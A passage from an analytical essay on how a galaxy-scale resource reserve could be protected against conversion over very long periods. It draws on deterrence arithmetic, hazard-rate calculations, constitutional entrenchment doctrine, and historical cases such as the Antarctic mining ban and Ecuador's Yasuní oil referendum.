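or equivalently when s > C/(G + C). With G = 10,000 and C = 100, it should try once its chance of success passes about 1 per cent. Doubling the penalty raises this threshold only to about 2 per cent. To deter a faction that had an even chance of winning, the guardians would need a penalty of 10,000, as large as the prize.

Penalties are limited because a faction cannot lose more than everything it has, but the prize has no such limit for people who care about total happiness. If they believed that converting the Milky Way would create 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> happy lives, no punishment they faced would matter much by comparison. The threat of punishment is also hard to make credible, because punishing people after a failed attempt uses resources and does not undo the attack, so merciful guardians may prefer to pardon them.

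Rewarding the faction for leaving the reserve alone has similar limits. If it receives R for doing so and forfeits R by attacking, the threshold becomes (C + R)/(G + C), which is again about 2 per cent when R = 100. Parliament had more success with this approach when it gave William III enough tax revenue to govern and to fight France, which removed a major reason for seizing property. William needed a limited amount of money, while a hedonist who thinks every additional star is worth converting would always want more.

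To protect the reserve against a faction with very large stakes, guardians therefore have to lower s, the faction's chance of success. In the example, cutting that chance from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent turns the faction's expected gain of 102 into an expected loss of 49.5. Guardians could lower s by strengthening the defences or by ensuring that nobody could take the whole reserve at once. They could also keep conversion machinery far away, so that a captor would have to build its own while others organized against it. In a rough parallel from English history, Parliament's supporters in 1641 destroyed the administrative apparatus that had enforced the Crown's changes to property rights. North and Weingast think its absence later restrained Parliament too, because many interests would have opposed creating a new one.

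The faction acts on its own estimate of s, which may be too high. Guardians therefore have a reason to make the strength of their defences widely known, even if they keep the details secret. They should also aim to keep the true value of s well below the 1 per cent threshold. If a hundred overconfident factions each attacked with a true 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 63 per cent.

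### Visible boundaries and small exceptions

Deterrence also requires someone to notice the attempt. If the guardians detected only one failed attempt in ten, the expected penalty in the example would fall from 100 to 10, and the faction would try once its chance of success passed 0.1 per cent.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules so that everybody can see when a policymaker departs from them. This matters most when no higher authority can enforce the rule. Levinson describes how a leader who ignores an election result gives scattered opponents a signal to act together. After 1688, the Declaration of Rights likewise set out the kinds of conduct for which an English king could lose his throne. A rule that no conversion machinery may pass a certain boundary could work in the same way for a reserve, whereas a rule against "excessive" use would leave people arguing about whether anyone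 had broken it.

The choice of boundary affects how easily people can check whether it is being respected. Stars move around a galaxy, so they would constantly cross a line through the middle of the Milky Way, and each crossing could start a dispute. A boundary in the nearly empty space around the galaxy would cause fewer disputes. Measuring the reserve by usable energy would better serve people who want insurance, but outsiders would find it harder to audit a store of cold hydrogen than to see whether a ship had crossed a line.

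A simple rule will sometimes forbid something sensible, such as dismantling a star that is about to explode near a settlement. People will then ask for exceptions, and small exceptions add up. The English Crown lost its lands this way. Elizabeth I sold a quarter of them after the war with Spain, James I sold another quarter, and Charles I sold the rest. When James came to the throne, the lands supplied roughly half of the Crown's annual revenue, so each sale made the next year's deficit worse and another sale more likely. The Stuarts also sold dispensations, which exempted individuals from particular laws. James promised to sell only a fixed number of baronetcies at £1,095 each but sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

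If the guardians of a reserve released 0.1 per cent of what remained at each request, half of it would be gone after 693 requests. At one request a century, this would take about 70,000 years, without anyone ever voting to give up half the reserve. The losses might accelerate, because each release would make the people who asked for it richer and better able to ask again. The founders could limit all releases combined to, say, 5 per cent of the original reserve, but people who reached the limit would have a strong reason to demand a higher one.

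### Surviving for a billion years

Even a well-protected reserve has some hazard rate, the chance of losing it in a given period if it has survived until then. If this rate is a constant h per year, the chance of surviving for t years is about e<sup>−ht</sup>. At 0.1 per cent a year, the reserve has a half-life of about 690 years, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years is less than one in 20,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, h must be about 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or roughly one chance in 1.4 billion each year.

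Founders could not learn from experience that they had achieved such a low rate. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has run for n years without failing, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its annual hazard rate is below 3/n. A thousand years without a failure would show only that the rate was probably below 0.3 per cent a year.

When the hazard rate h is uncertain, a reserve is more likely to last than the average rate suggests. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent a year or 10<sup>−11</sup> a year. The average is 0.05 per cent, and a reserve with that constant rate would have essentially no chance of lasting a billion years. But if the lower rate is correct, the reserve has a 99 per cent chance of lasting that long, so its overall chance is nearly 50 per cent. If it survived the first 10,000 years, observers could be almost certain that the lower rate was correct,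 provided these were the only two possibilities and the rate stayed constant.

The hazard rate might also fall over time. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in a slot. He expects fewer upheavals once a civilization has discovered nearly all possible technologies. The rate could also fall if rulers secure lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, by using each secure period to arrange a longer one. MacAskill's scenario of this kind is called lock-in escape velocity.

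MacAskill says only that the rulers would "very probably" survive each stage. Suppose that the guardians of a reserve also proceeded in stages, the first lasting ten years and each later one twice as long as the one before, with a 1 per cent chance of failure in each. After n stages they would have lasted 10(2<sup>n</sup> − 1) years, so they would pass a billion years in the 27th stage. Their chance of completing all 27 would be 0.99<sup>27</sup>, or about 76 per cent. The hazard rate in the first stage would be about 0.1 per cent a year, which would give a half-life of 690 years if it stayed constant. By the last stage, which would take 671 million years, the rate would have fallen to about 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> a year. If the chance of failure at each stage were 5 per cent, the chance of completing all 27 would fall to 25 per cent, and at 10 per cent it would be about 6 per cent.

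Even with a 1 per cent chance of failure at each stage, the guardians would eventually fail if the stages continued forever, since their chance of surviving n stages, 0.99<sup>n</sup>, approaches zero as n grows. They have some chance of surviving forever only if the chances of failure shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If p<sub>k</sub> is the chance of failure in stage k, and failure is not certain at any stage, the product (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)… stays above zero exactly when p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub> + … is finite. For example, if the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and halves at each stage, the chances add up to 2 per cent, and the guardians have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever. If the chance is instead 1/k per cent at stage k, the sum is infinite and the guardians would eventually fail.

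It is less clear that guardians could reduce the risk in this way. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes a benign version of the process, in which people agree to a short pause for reflection, such as a one-month pause in AI development, and then decide whether to extend it. A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that MacAskill's rulers want power at every stage, whereas people who pause to think may come to want something else. The guardians of a reserve could change their goals in the same way. They would have good reason to reduce the risk of invasion, but no obvious reason to prevent themselves from being persuaded that conversion was right. AI guardians with fixed goals might remove that risk, but they could not correct a mistake in those goals.

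A renewable reserve would still be easier to start than a permanent one. The founders could protect it for a century and let their successors decide whether to renew it with better information. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of renewing it for another century, the reserve would have a half-life of about 6,900 years. To last much longer, it would need either longer terms or successors who became steadily more likely to renew. Another reader of MacAskill's post pointed out that people who dislike long pauses may oppose even a short one if its supporters say openly that they hope to extend it. Similarly, a faction that wanted to use the reserve's resources would have the same reason to oppose the first century of protection as to oppose permanent protection.

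## Constitutional entrenchment

Founders who want a promise to outlast them usually write it into a constitution and entrench it, meaning they make it harder to change than ordinary law. A clause protecting the reserve might forbid anyone to build or run conversion machinery inside the Milky Way. If later people generally obey their constitution, for the kinds of reasons Levinson collected, the entrenchment rule determines how many of them must agree, and for how long, before they can lawfully drop the clause.

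### Larger majorities and more bodies

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, often two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes. How long it delays a change depends on how fast opinion moves. Suppose that support for opening the reserve starts at 30 per cent and rises by one percentage point every decade. It would pass 50 per cent after 200 years and reach 75 per cent after 450, so a three-quarters rule would protect the reserve for 250 years longer than a simple majority rule. If support levelled off at 60 per cent, the three-quarters rule would protect the reserve for as long as opinion stayed there.

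A legislature can reach the threshold without matching support among voters. In Hungary's 2010 election, the Fidesz party won slightly more than half the vote but two-thirds of the seats, which was enough to pass a new constitution the following year. The problem would be worse in a civilization of digital minds, because a faction could copy its members. If N voters opposed release, 3N copies voting for it would make a three-quarters majority. The founders could give each settled star system one delegate regardless of its population, but they would then have to entrench that rule as firmly as the reserve.

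Some constitutions require several bodies to consent to an amendment. In the United States, for example, three-quarters of the states must ratify it. If three bodies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of approving a proposal to release the reserve, the chance that all three would approve it would be 0.1 per cent. If one movement always controlled either all three or none, the chance would be 10 per cent, and the extra bodies would add no protection. An assembly of settlers and an assembly of people outside the reserve would probably disagree more often than two chambers elected by the same voters.

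### Votes separated by time

Several Scandinavian countries require parliament to approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) describes a stricter rule in the French constitution of 1791, which barred amendments for ten years and then required three successive legislatures to approve a change before a special assembly could make it. Nobody completed the procedure, because the constitutional monarchy fell in 1792.

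A reserve could have much longer intervals between votes. Suppose that release requires three successful votes, held a century apart, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing. The chance that all three pass is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If a majority for release, once formed, instead has a 90 per cent chance of lasting until the next vote, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1 per cent.

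These figures cover one set of three votes, but a faction could keep trying. If people vote every century and release requires three successes in a row, the average wait depends heavily on how long majorities last. The wait in the second row of the table starts from a majority against release. From one vote to the next, such a majority turns into a majority for release about 1.1 per cent of the time, which keeps the long-run share of favourable majorities at 10 per cent.

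| How opinion behaves | Average wait if one vote is enough | Average wait if release needs three votes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Each vote has an independent 10% chance | 1,000 years | 111,000 years |
| A majority for release has a 90% chance of lasting a century | 9,000 years | 11,300 years |

The three-vote rule makes the reserve last 111 times as long when the threat is passing enthusiasm, but only about a quarter longer when it is lasting drift. Requiring more votes would not help much against drift, since a majority that durable would still have a 3.9 per cent chance of winning ten in a row. Longer gaps between votes work better. A gap of a thousand years lowers the chance of winning three in a row from 8.1 to about 1.4 per cent, because more movements collapse while they wait. But if members of the faction had altered their own minds so that they could never give up their belief in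 hedonium, their majority might last through any gap.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

An unamendable clause removes a subject from the amendment process. Roznai reports that 17 per cent of the world's constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 had at least one, compared with 27 per cent of those enacted between 1945 and 1988 and 53 per cent of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* lists minority rights, religion and matters that have caused bitterness in the past as typical subjects. It advises drafters to be careful, since even a united parliament with strong public support might be unable to change such a clause. The increase shows that drafters like these clauses, but it is only weak evidence that the clauses work.

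The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*. The Basic Law was adopted in 1949, sixteen years after the German parliament had voted, by more than the required two-thirds majority, to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Under Article 79, two-thirds majorities in both houses can still amend most of the Basic Law. They may not abolish the division of the country into states or the states' participation in making laws, or change the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which protect human dignity and establish a democratic and social federal state. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaks these limits.

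A reserve clause could copy this wording and forbid any amendment that affects the principle of an unconverted Milky Way. Judges would then have to decide whether releasing one star affected the principle, a question that a simple boundary rule would avoid.

Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects. According to Roznai, most unamendable clauses have this gap, and some lawyers think legislators may use it by first repealing the ban on amendment, which nothing expressly forbids, and then amending what the ban used to protect. In 1989 Portugal's legislators removed collective ownership of the means of production from the 1976 constitution's list of unamendable parts, and nobody asked the constitutional court to review the change. Roznai regards the two-step method as a fraud on the constitution and argues that judges should read every such clause as protecting itself.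 Of all the ways around an entrenched clause, this method is the easiest to block on paper, because the founders of a reserve could put the ban and the amendment procedure on the list of things that nobody may amend. They would then not need to rely on sympathetic judges.

Whether the clause can be permanent also depends on who adopts it. In 1861 Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery. Roznai argues that a later amendment could have repealed it. In his theory, the people who adopt a constitution delegate part of their authority to whoever may amend it, much as the creator of a trust delegates authority to a trustee. The trustee must follow the terms of the trust but cannot add terms that bind the next trustee. If Roznai is right, people who added a reserve by ordinary amendment could not make it permanent, even if they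 declared it eternal. The reserve would have to be in the original constitution.

### The basic structure doctrine in India

India's Supreme Court protects parts of the constitution although the text contains no unamendable clause. In 1967 it ruled that Parliament could not amend fundamental rights. Indira Gandhi's government responded in 1971 with amendments that reversed the ruling and limited the court's power to review such changes. The court decided a challenge to these amendments in 1973, in *Kesavananda Bharati*, by seven votes to six. Verfassungsblog's *50 Years of Kesavananda Bharti* explains that the majority compromised by letting Parliament amend any provision but not damage or destroy the constitution's basic structure, because Parliament owes its own power to the constitution.

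The judges in the majority disagreed about what the basic structure was, and each offered his own list. Chief Justice Sikri's included democratic government, federalism and secularism. Later judges added equality and the independence of the judiciary. The judges left room for change, and according to Verfassungsblog, Parliament could even replace the parliamentary system with a presidential one if citizens demanded it.

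Under a similar doctrine, judges would probably stop a legislature from abolishing a reserve outright, but they would find it harder to stop a gradual loss through small releases, since each release alone would leave the basic structure intact. A court that can discover unwritten principles might also discover one that favours conversion. If the constitution also promised to promote the welfare of all sentient beings, hedonist judges could rule that the reserve itself violated the basic structure.

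### Ways round the clause

Judges can defeat a clause without amending it. Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term, made the limit unamendable and removed from office any official who proposed to change it. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the limit violated the rights of people who wanted to run again, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) treats reinterpretation as a substitute for amendment, so that blocking one increases the pressure for the other. It cites the United States in the 1930s, where amendment was difficult and judges adapted the constitution instead.

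For a reserve, disputes would probably be about what counts as "conversion". A company might fill a star system with a trillion blissful minds and claim that they were settlers who had chosen an unusual way of life. The founders could make this harder by setting a physical limit, such as the share of each star's output that anyone may use for computing. Engineers could measure that share, but a strict limit would also restrict settlers who wanted ordinary digital lives. A clause could therefore only partly resist reinterpretation, and making it more precise would take away some of the freedom that the reserve might exist to protect.

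Emergency powers let a government act first and argue about legality later. During India's emergency of 1975 to 1977, the government suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. It also passed the 42nd Amendment to undo *Kesavananda*. The Supreme Court struck down the relevant parts in 1980, after the emergency had ended. A reserve clause could forbid amendments and releases during an emergency and for a century afterwards. That would remove the legal excuse, but a government that ignored the clause would need only enough time to start the machinery. Unlike an amendment, the conversion of a star could not be reversed by a court years later. The clause would therefore protect against emergency powers mainly if conversion took longer than emergencies usually last.

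A government can also change the judges. Gandhi's government appointed nine during Sikri's time as chief justice, and Verfassungsblog counts eight as the government's nominees. The government still lost *Kesavananda*, so packing a court does not guarantee the result. The day after the judgment, it broke with custom by passing over three senior judges who had ruled against it and appointing a more favourable colleague as chief justice. The Supreme Court later took control of judicial appointments, and in 2015 it used the basic structure doctrine to strike down a commission that would have weakened that control. India's vice-president attacked the doctrine in 2023, asking whether Parliament should submit its decisions to another institution.

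The founders of a reserve could make its court slower to pack by fixing the number of seats and staggering the judges' terms. Suppose the court has nine seats, each judge serves for 900 years and one seat becomes vacant each century. To gain a majority, a faction would need to fill five seats in a row, which would mean controlling appointments for 400 years, from the first vacancy to the fifth. If it had a 90 per cent chance of keeping control from each vacancy to the next, it would succeed about 66 per cent of the time once it had made the first appointment. The rules would therefore protect the court better against a brief attempt to pack it than against a sustained one. Letting the judges choose their own successors would shut out the faction, but it would also make the court harder to correct if the judges themselves came to favour conversion.

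No clause can prevent people from replacing the whole constitution. Roznai accepts that an unamendable clause binds only those who act under the constitution, and that the people can remove it by adopting a new one. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Rulers can also replace a constitution without the people's free consent. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another.

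A clause might survive replacement if the new drafters copied it. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, compared with 0.98 for a constitution before and after a year of amendments. Drafters evidently keep many features of the old constitution, but they have little reason to keep a clause if removing it is why they are writing a new one.

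### How long constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues compiled the constitutional history of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792 constitutions. Later ones had replaced 518 of these, governments had formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. Using a statistical method that accounts for constitutions still in force, they estimated an average lifespan of 17 years. Half of all constitutions end within 18 years, and only 19 per cent last 50. In a later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they put the median lifespan at 19 years.

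The average lifespan of constitutions differs widely by region: 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Brian Christopher Jones, who used observed lifespans and counted only replacements as endings, found a mean of 43 years for 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America. Elkins and colleagues found an average of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years since, a decline that remained when they controlled for other influences.

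If half of all constitutions end within 18 years at a constant rate, the hazard rate is about 3.9 per cent a year, roughly 55 million times the rate that would give a reserve an even chance of lasting a billion years. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the risk changes with age. It peaks at around 10 and 35 years and seems to fall only as a constitution approaches 50, after which few remain to study. Sweden's lasted 165 years before the country replaced it in 1974, but even that is a very short record from which to judge a reserve.

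Elkins and colleagues attribute the end of most of these constitutions to the ambitions of presidents and prime ministers. A leader whose plans conflict with the constitution can obey it, have it amended or reinterpreted, or discard it. Coups and defeat in war increase the risk that a constitution will end, though more than half survive major shocks. Constitutions are more likely to survive where courts can review whether laws comply with them, and where they are easy to amend.

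Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last much longer. The researchers used each constitution's formal rules, such as the size of the majority and the number of bodies involved, to predict how often it would be amended. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. These are correlations, and part of the gap may arise because drafters in unstable countries choose rigid rules in the hope of creating stability. The estimates are also less precise than the published margins of error suggest, because those margins ignore the uncertainty in the predicted amendment rates.

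A constitution can survive by giving up the clause that protects the reserve. If nobody ever amends that clause in a rigid constitution, it has the same chance of lasting 50 years as the constitution itself, which is 13 per cent. A flexible constitution has a 70 per cent chance of lasting that long, but an amendment could still remove the clause. The clause's chance of lasting 50 years is therefore 0.7 × (1 − a)<sup>50</sup>, where a is the yearly chance of losing it by amendment. The flexible constitution protects the clause better as long as a is below about 3.3 per cent.

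The founders could try to get both advantages by entrenching only the reserve and making the rest of the constitution easy to amend. This should remove many ordinary reasons for replacing the constitution, since a president who wanted a longer term or a province that wanted more power could get it by amendment. The hedonists would still have a reason to replace it, because the one clause they wanted to change would be hard to amend.

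### Whether unamendable clauses deter change

Roznai thinks that calling a clause unamendable makes legislators hesitate and forces them to argue in public before they remove it. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can count the amendments that legislators decided not to propose. Court records, such as the 153 European rulings from 1945 to 2016 that Michael Hein analysed on whether constitutional amendments were constitutional, cover only the disputes that went ahead. In *Author Interview*, Roznai recalls a Turkish case from about 2008 in which judges struck down an amendment for violating secularism, a principle that the constitution made unamendable. Such a clause can therefore be enforced while the judges are independent and the government obeys them.

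Data on 1,262 periods in office in 157 countries between 1950 and 2015 allow a rough test of whether unamendable provisions help preserve respect for a constitution. Country experts rated how far each government respected its constitution, so the ratings show whether respect declined under a particular leader. Overall, declines showed no clear link to whether the constitution contained an unamendable provision, but in high-income countries, leaders bound by one were less likely to erode respect for the constitution. The data do not distinguish a clause about democracy from one about the national flag, and rich countries with these clauses may differ from those without them in ways the comparison missed.

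Recent writers put less trust in legal barriers alone. Ronald Tinnevelt (2025) argues that scholars of democratic decline have focused on formal safeguards and partly neglected the public attitudes that support them. *From Militant Democracy to Militant Constitutionalism*, a symposium introduction published by I-CONnect, also argues that courts and other institutions are insufficient unless citizens are willing to mobilize.

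Mexico's ban on re-electing presidents is an example of a clause that public support has protected better than its legal form. Elkins and colleagues credit its survival since 1917 to the constitution's enormous legitimacy. They slightly overstate its record, because in 1927 legislators loosened the ban so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could return. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office, and legislators restored the full ban in 1933. The six-year lapse did little lasting damage to the Mexican rule, but if a reserve clause lapsed for as long, the reserve could lose whatever a faction had time to convert.

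## How protected land, minerals and funds have fared

Governments have promised to leave some valuable things alone, including forests, oil fields, the minerals of Antarctica and large sums of money. A reserve would resemble these more than the rights and procedures that constitutions mostly protect, because people who broke the promise would gain something they could use or sell.

### Legal rollbacks of protected areas

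*The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin et al., 2019) is the broadest count of cases in which governments weakened the legal protection of parks and nature reserves. Between 1892 and 2018, 73 countries enacted at least 3,749 such changes: 2,705 downgrades, which allowed more human activity in a protected area; 698 downsizings, which redrew its boundary to make it smaller; and 346 abolitions. These changes removed 519,857 square kilometres from protection and loosened the rules on a further 1,659,972. The area removed equals about 2.6 per cent of the land that governments protect now, which is roughly 20 million square kilometres, or nearly 15 per cent of the world's land.

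Downgrades were almost eight times as common as abolitions. Founders of a reserve should therefore expect more proposals to permit another activity inside it than proposals to abolish it.

Of the changes with a known cause, 62 per cent were connected with industrial projects such as roads, dams, mines and commercial farms, and another 28 per cent with local demand for land or with land claims. Some of the changes were justified. In the United States, 186 of the 269 recorded changes came from a single 2016 regulation that let Native American tribes gather plants in national parks if the gathering would do no significant ecological harm. Counting this regulation as 186 losses exaggerates how often the American government gave in to pressure.

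The same problem affects the global total. Legal actions that covered several protected areas at once accounted for 89 per cent of the changes, so the number of separate decisions was far below 3,749. Colombia, for example, changed national laws to allow mining, farming and infrastructure, which affected 85 per cent of its protected areas. If a reserve were divided into thousands of parcels under one law, a legislature could similarly open all of them with one vote.

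The count is too low in other respects. Golden Kroner and colleagues searched the archives systematically in only some countries, and they could not obtain many governments' legal documents. They also counted only changes in the law, so the count omits illegal logging that a government ignored and oil permits in Bolivian parks where the law allowed extraction from the start. They date 78 per cent of the changes to 2000 or later, although they print the number of cases beside the wrong period. That share is probably high partly because there are more protected areas now and better records of recent laws.

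Governments later reversed 24 per cent of the changes worldwide and 67 per cent of those in the Amazonian countries. Reversal can be quick when it needs only a signature. President Trump cut Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by 85 per cent in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. But restoring a boundary does not undo what people did to the land while it was unprotected. Congress removed 30 per cent of Yosemite National Park in 1905 to allow forestry and mining, and the forests that stayed outside the park are more fragmented today than those that kept or regained protection.

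Over 30 years, Congress rejected 114 proposals to allow drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. In 2017, supporters of drilling added a provision allowing it to a tax bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority, and it became law. The refuge's defenders had to win every time to keep drilling out. However, the government received no bids when it offered drilling leases there in January 2025, so the law had not yet led to much drilling.

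### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave three oil fields undeveloped under Yasuní National Park, in the country's part of the Amazon. In return he asked other countries for $3.6 billion, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The fields were thought to hold some 846 million barrels. By August 2013 donors had paid only about $13 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the target, and Correa withdrew the offer.

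Each donor had a reason to let others pay, since everyone would benefit from the forest and the lower emissions. Donors also had to trust later presidents not to drill. Ecuador offered donors certificates promising a refund if it drilled, but a refund would not restore the oil, and a government short of money might not pay it.

Correa could legally start drilling under the 2008 constitution. It banned extraction in protected areas but let the National Assembly make an exception, at the president's request, by declaring extraction to be in the national interest. The Assembly did this in 2013 for two oil blocks in the park, including Block 43, which covers the three fields (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A president with a loyal majority could use the exception within weeks.

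The campaign group Yasunidos submitted more than 700,000 signatures in 2014 to force a referendum, but the electoral authority rejected over half of them, and the vote did not take place until August 2023. According to Mongabay (2023), more than 5.2 million people voted to keep the oil underground indefinitely and 3.6 million voted against. By then the state oil company, Petroecuador, had been working in the block for seven years, so voters were asking the government to give up income it was already receiving.

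The Constitutional Court gave the government a year to close the block. According to Engineering News' *Ecuador starts to shut down oil drilling on nature reserve*, the energy ministry shut the first of 247 wells just after that year ended and said that closing them all would take about five and a half years. Petroecuador said it had closed ten wells by the end of 2024 and planned to close 48 more in 2025, according to AméricaEconomía's *Yasuní ITT* (2025), but Human Rights Watch (2025) noted that the government's count for 2024 was five. In May 2026 Juan Bay, a leader of the Waorani people who live in the area, told Mongabay (2026) that the total was still ten. At a rate of ten wells every 21 months, closing the remaining 237 would take about 41 years.

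The block produced nearly 15 million barrels in 2025, the first full calendar year after the court's deadline, an average of 1,245,225 a month. It supplied 9.4 per cent of Ecuador's crude oil. President Daniel Noboa's government postponed the closure until 2029, saying that immediate closure would damage the economy.

Opponents of drilling in the block have won nearly every formal contest since 2023. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that the drilling violated the rights of the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two peoples who live nearby in voluntary isolation, and ordered Ecuador to prohibit it. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuadorian Rights Group Files Case to Enforce Amazon Oil Referendum* (2025) covers Yasunidos's return to the Constitutional Court to demand enforcement of the referendum. La República's *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero* (2026) reports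 that the Waorani again called on the government in August 2026 to speed up the dismantling. They also marched in the town of Puyo to mark the vote's third anniversary, but Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) reported that the wells were still producing.

Yasunidos says Ecuador's electoral tribunal imposed an $18,000 penalty on two members who promoted the Yasuní referendum. The Constitutional Court declined to hear their challenge, according to Ecuadorinmediato's *YASunidos anuncia que llevará a instancias internacionales sanciones por consulta del Yasuní* (2026).

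Ecuador could still leave the remaining oil in the ground, but it cannot recover the barrels it has sold. Disease or the loss of hunting grounds might also prevent the isolated peoples from returning to isolation after contact with outsiders.

The judges could order Petroecuador to stop pumping, but they could not close a well themselves, and the government that controlled the company needed its revenue. Delay helped the government because the pumps kept running during the dispute. If a reserve's guardians had kept conversion machinery out, delay would help its defenders instead.

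### The Antarctic mining ban

Governments banned mining in Antarctica before any had begun. In 1988 they finished negotiating a convention that would have allowed mining under strict regulation, but it could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim in Antarctica joined. Australia refused, with support from France, and the two countries pressed for a ban instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. Campaigners led by the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition helped win the argument for a ban.

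Governments adopted a ban on Antarctic mining in 1991, and it took effect in January 1998. Article 7 of the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The ban has no expiry date, but the 29 current Consultative Parties, the countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs, can lift it at any time if they all agree.

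The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, although newspapers often report that it ends in 2048. ASOC's campaign page *The Antarctic Treaty* corrects this error. From January 2048, any Consultative Party may call a conference to review the agreement. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all the parties, provided that the majority includes three-quarters of the 26 countries that were Consultative Parties in 1991. At least 20 of those countries would have to vote for it, so seven could block it. To take effect, the amendment would then need ratification by three-quarters of the Consultative Parties (currently 29), including all 26 from 1991. Each of those 26 would therefore keep its veto, and only the three newer Consultative Parties would lose theirs.

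Under Article 25, whose full text appears in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*, any proposal at the conference to change the mining ban must include a binding set of rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions. This prevents a gap between the end of the old rule and agreement on a new one. A reserve could likewise require anyone proposing a release to submit the complete rules for it at the same time.

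Article 25 also lets countries leave the agreement if an amendment stalls. If a conference adopts an amendment that has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. Only from 2048 can a majority of all the parties, including 20 of the 26 countries in the 1991 group, make this possible by adopting an amendment. If they did so in 2048, the first countries could leave in 2053, even if the amendment stalled because just one of the 26 refused to ratify it. A similar exit from a reserve agreement could matter more, because a single faction that left with its machinery might convert many stars, while a single country would have trouble mining a continent on its own.

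The parties have kept the ban so far. All 29 Consultative Parties resolved in 2016 to continue it, partly in response to the reports about 2048, according to Offshore Energy's *Antarctic Treaty Parties Stand Firm behind Antarctic Mining Ban*. They reaffirmed it in 2023.

Requiring everybody's consent also makes it hard to add new protections. At the treaty meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, an overwhelming majority wanted to give the emperor penguin special protected status (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Host Country Communiqué*, 2026), but the meeting agreed only on monitoring and further advice. Guardians who could change a reserve's rules only by consensus would have the same difficulty banning a form of conversion that the founders had not foreseen.

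It is hard to know how much the law has done to prevent mining in Antarctica, because mining there would be extremely expensive anyway. In *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, an analysis for the Washington research institute CSIS, the former diplomat William Muntean argues that nature is a much greater obstacle than politics. Ice up to three miles deep covers more than 98 per cent of the land. Sea ice stops even heavy icebreakers for much of the year, and there are no commercial ports or airports. One geologist estimated in 2018 that drilling would be profitable only if oil rose above $200 a barrel, which it has never done.

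Muntean also points out that the treaty leaves a mining company without secure property rights. Governments have frozen their territorial claims, and inspectors may visit without warning, so a company could not keep competitors away from a deposit or keep its methods secret. This discourages investors who want a profit, but it would not discourage a hedonist, because a hedonist would be glad to see a competitor convert the same star.

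Russia may be preparing for a time when mining is worthwhile. In 2020 its state geological company announced potential oil and gas resources of about 70 billion tonnes, which S&P Global converts to 511 billion barrels. Potential resources are far less certain than oil a company has shown it can profitably extract. The South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2026) found nearly 20 references to the oil, gas or mineral potential of a single Antarctic sector in expedition reports by a subsidiary of the state company. In a report for the Hiroshima meeting, Russia acknowledged doing seismic work off that sector in 2024–25, when the survey ship's tracking signal placed it in the Baltic.

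Russia calls the surveys science, which Article 7 allows. Nobody has drilled a commercial well, and the claim that the ship disguised its position comes mainly from this one investigation. Still, no government submitted a paper about the surveys at Hiroshima. The ban is clear and backed by inspectors and compulsory dispute settlement, but these are of limited use if governments don't want a quarrel. A research exception would create the same loophole for a reserve, since a faction could map the reserve's fuel or test small conversion machines and call it science.

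The ban probably benefited from being early. Governments gave up a resource that nobody was yet using, as Elvis and Milligan hope people will do with most of the Solar System. In Yasuní, by contrast, voters acted when the wells and jobs already existed and the government already depended on the revenue. Antarctica is good evidence that an early ban can be easy to keep while demand is low, but much weaker evidence about what will happen when demand rises.

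### The Alaskan and Irish funds

Public savings are under pressure from the start because every government can find a use for cash. Alaska and Ireland both set up funds to keep current voters from spending money meant for future ones, but they used different legal protections.

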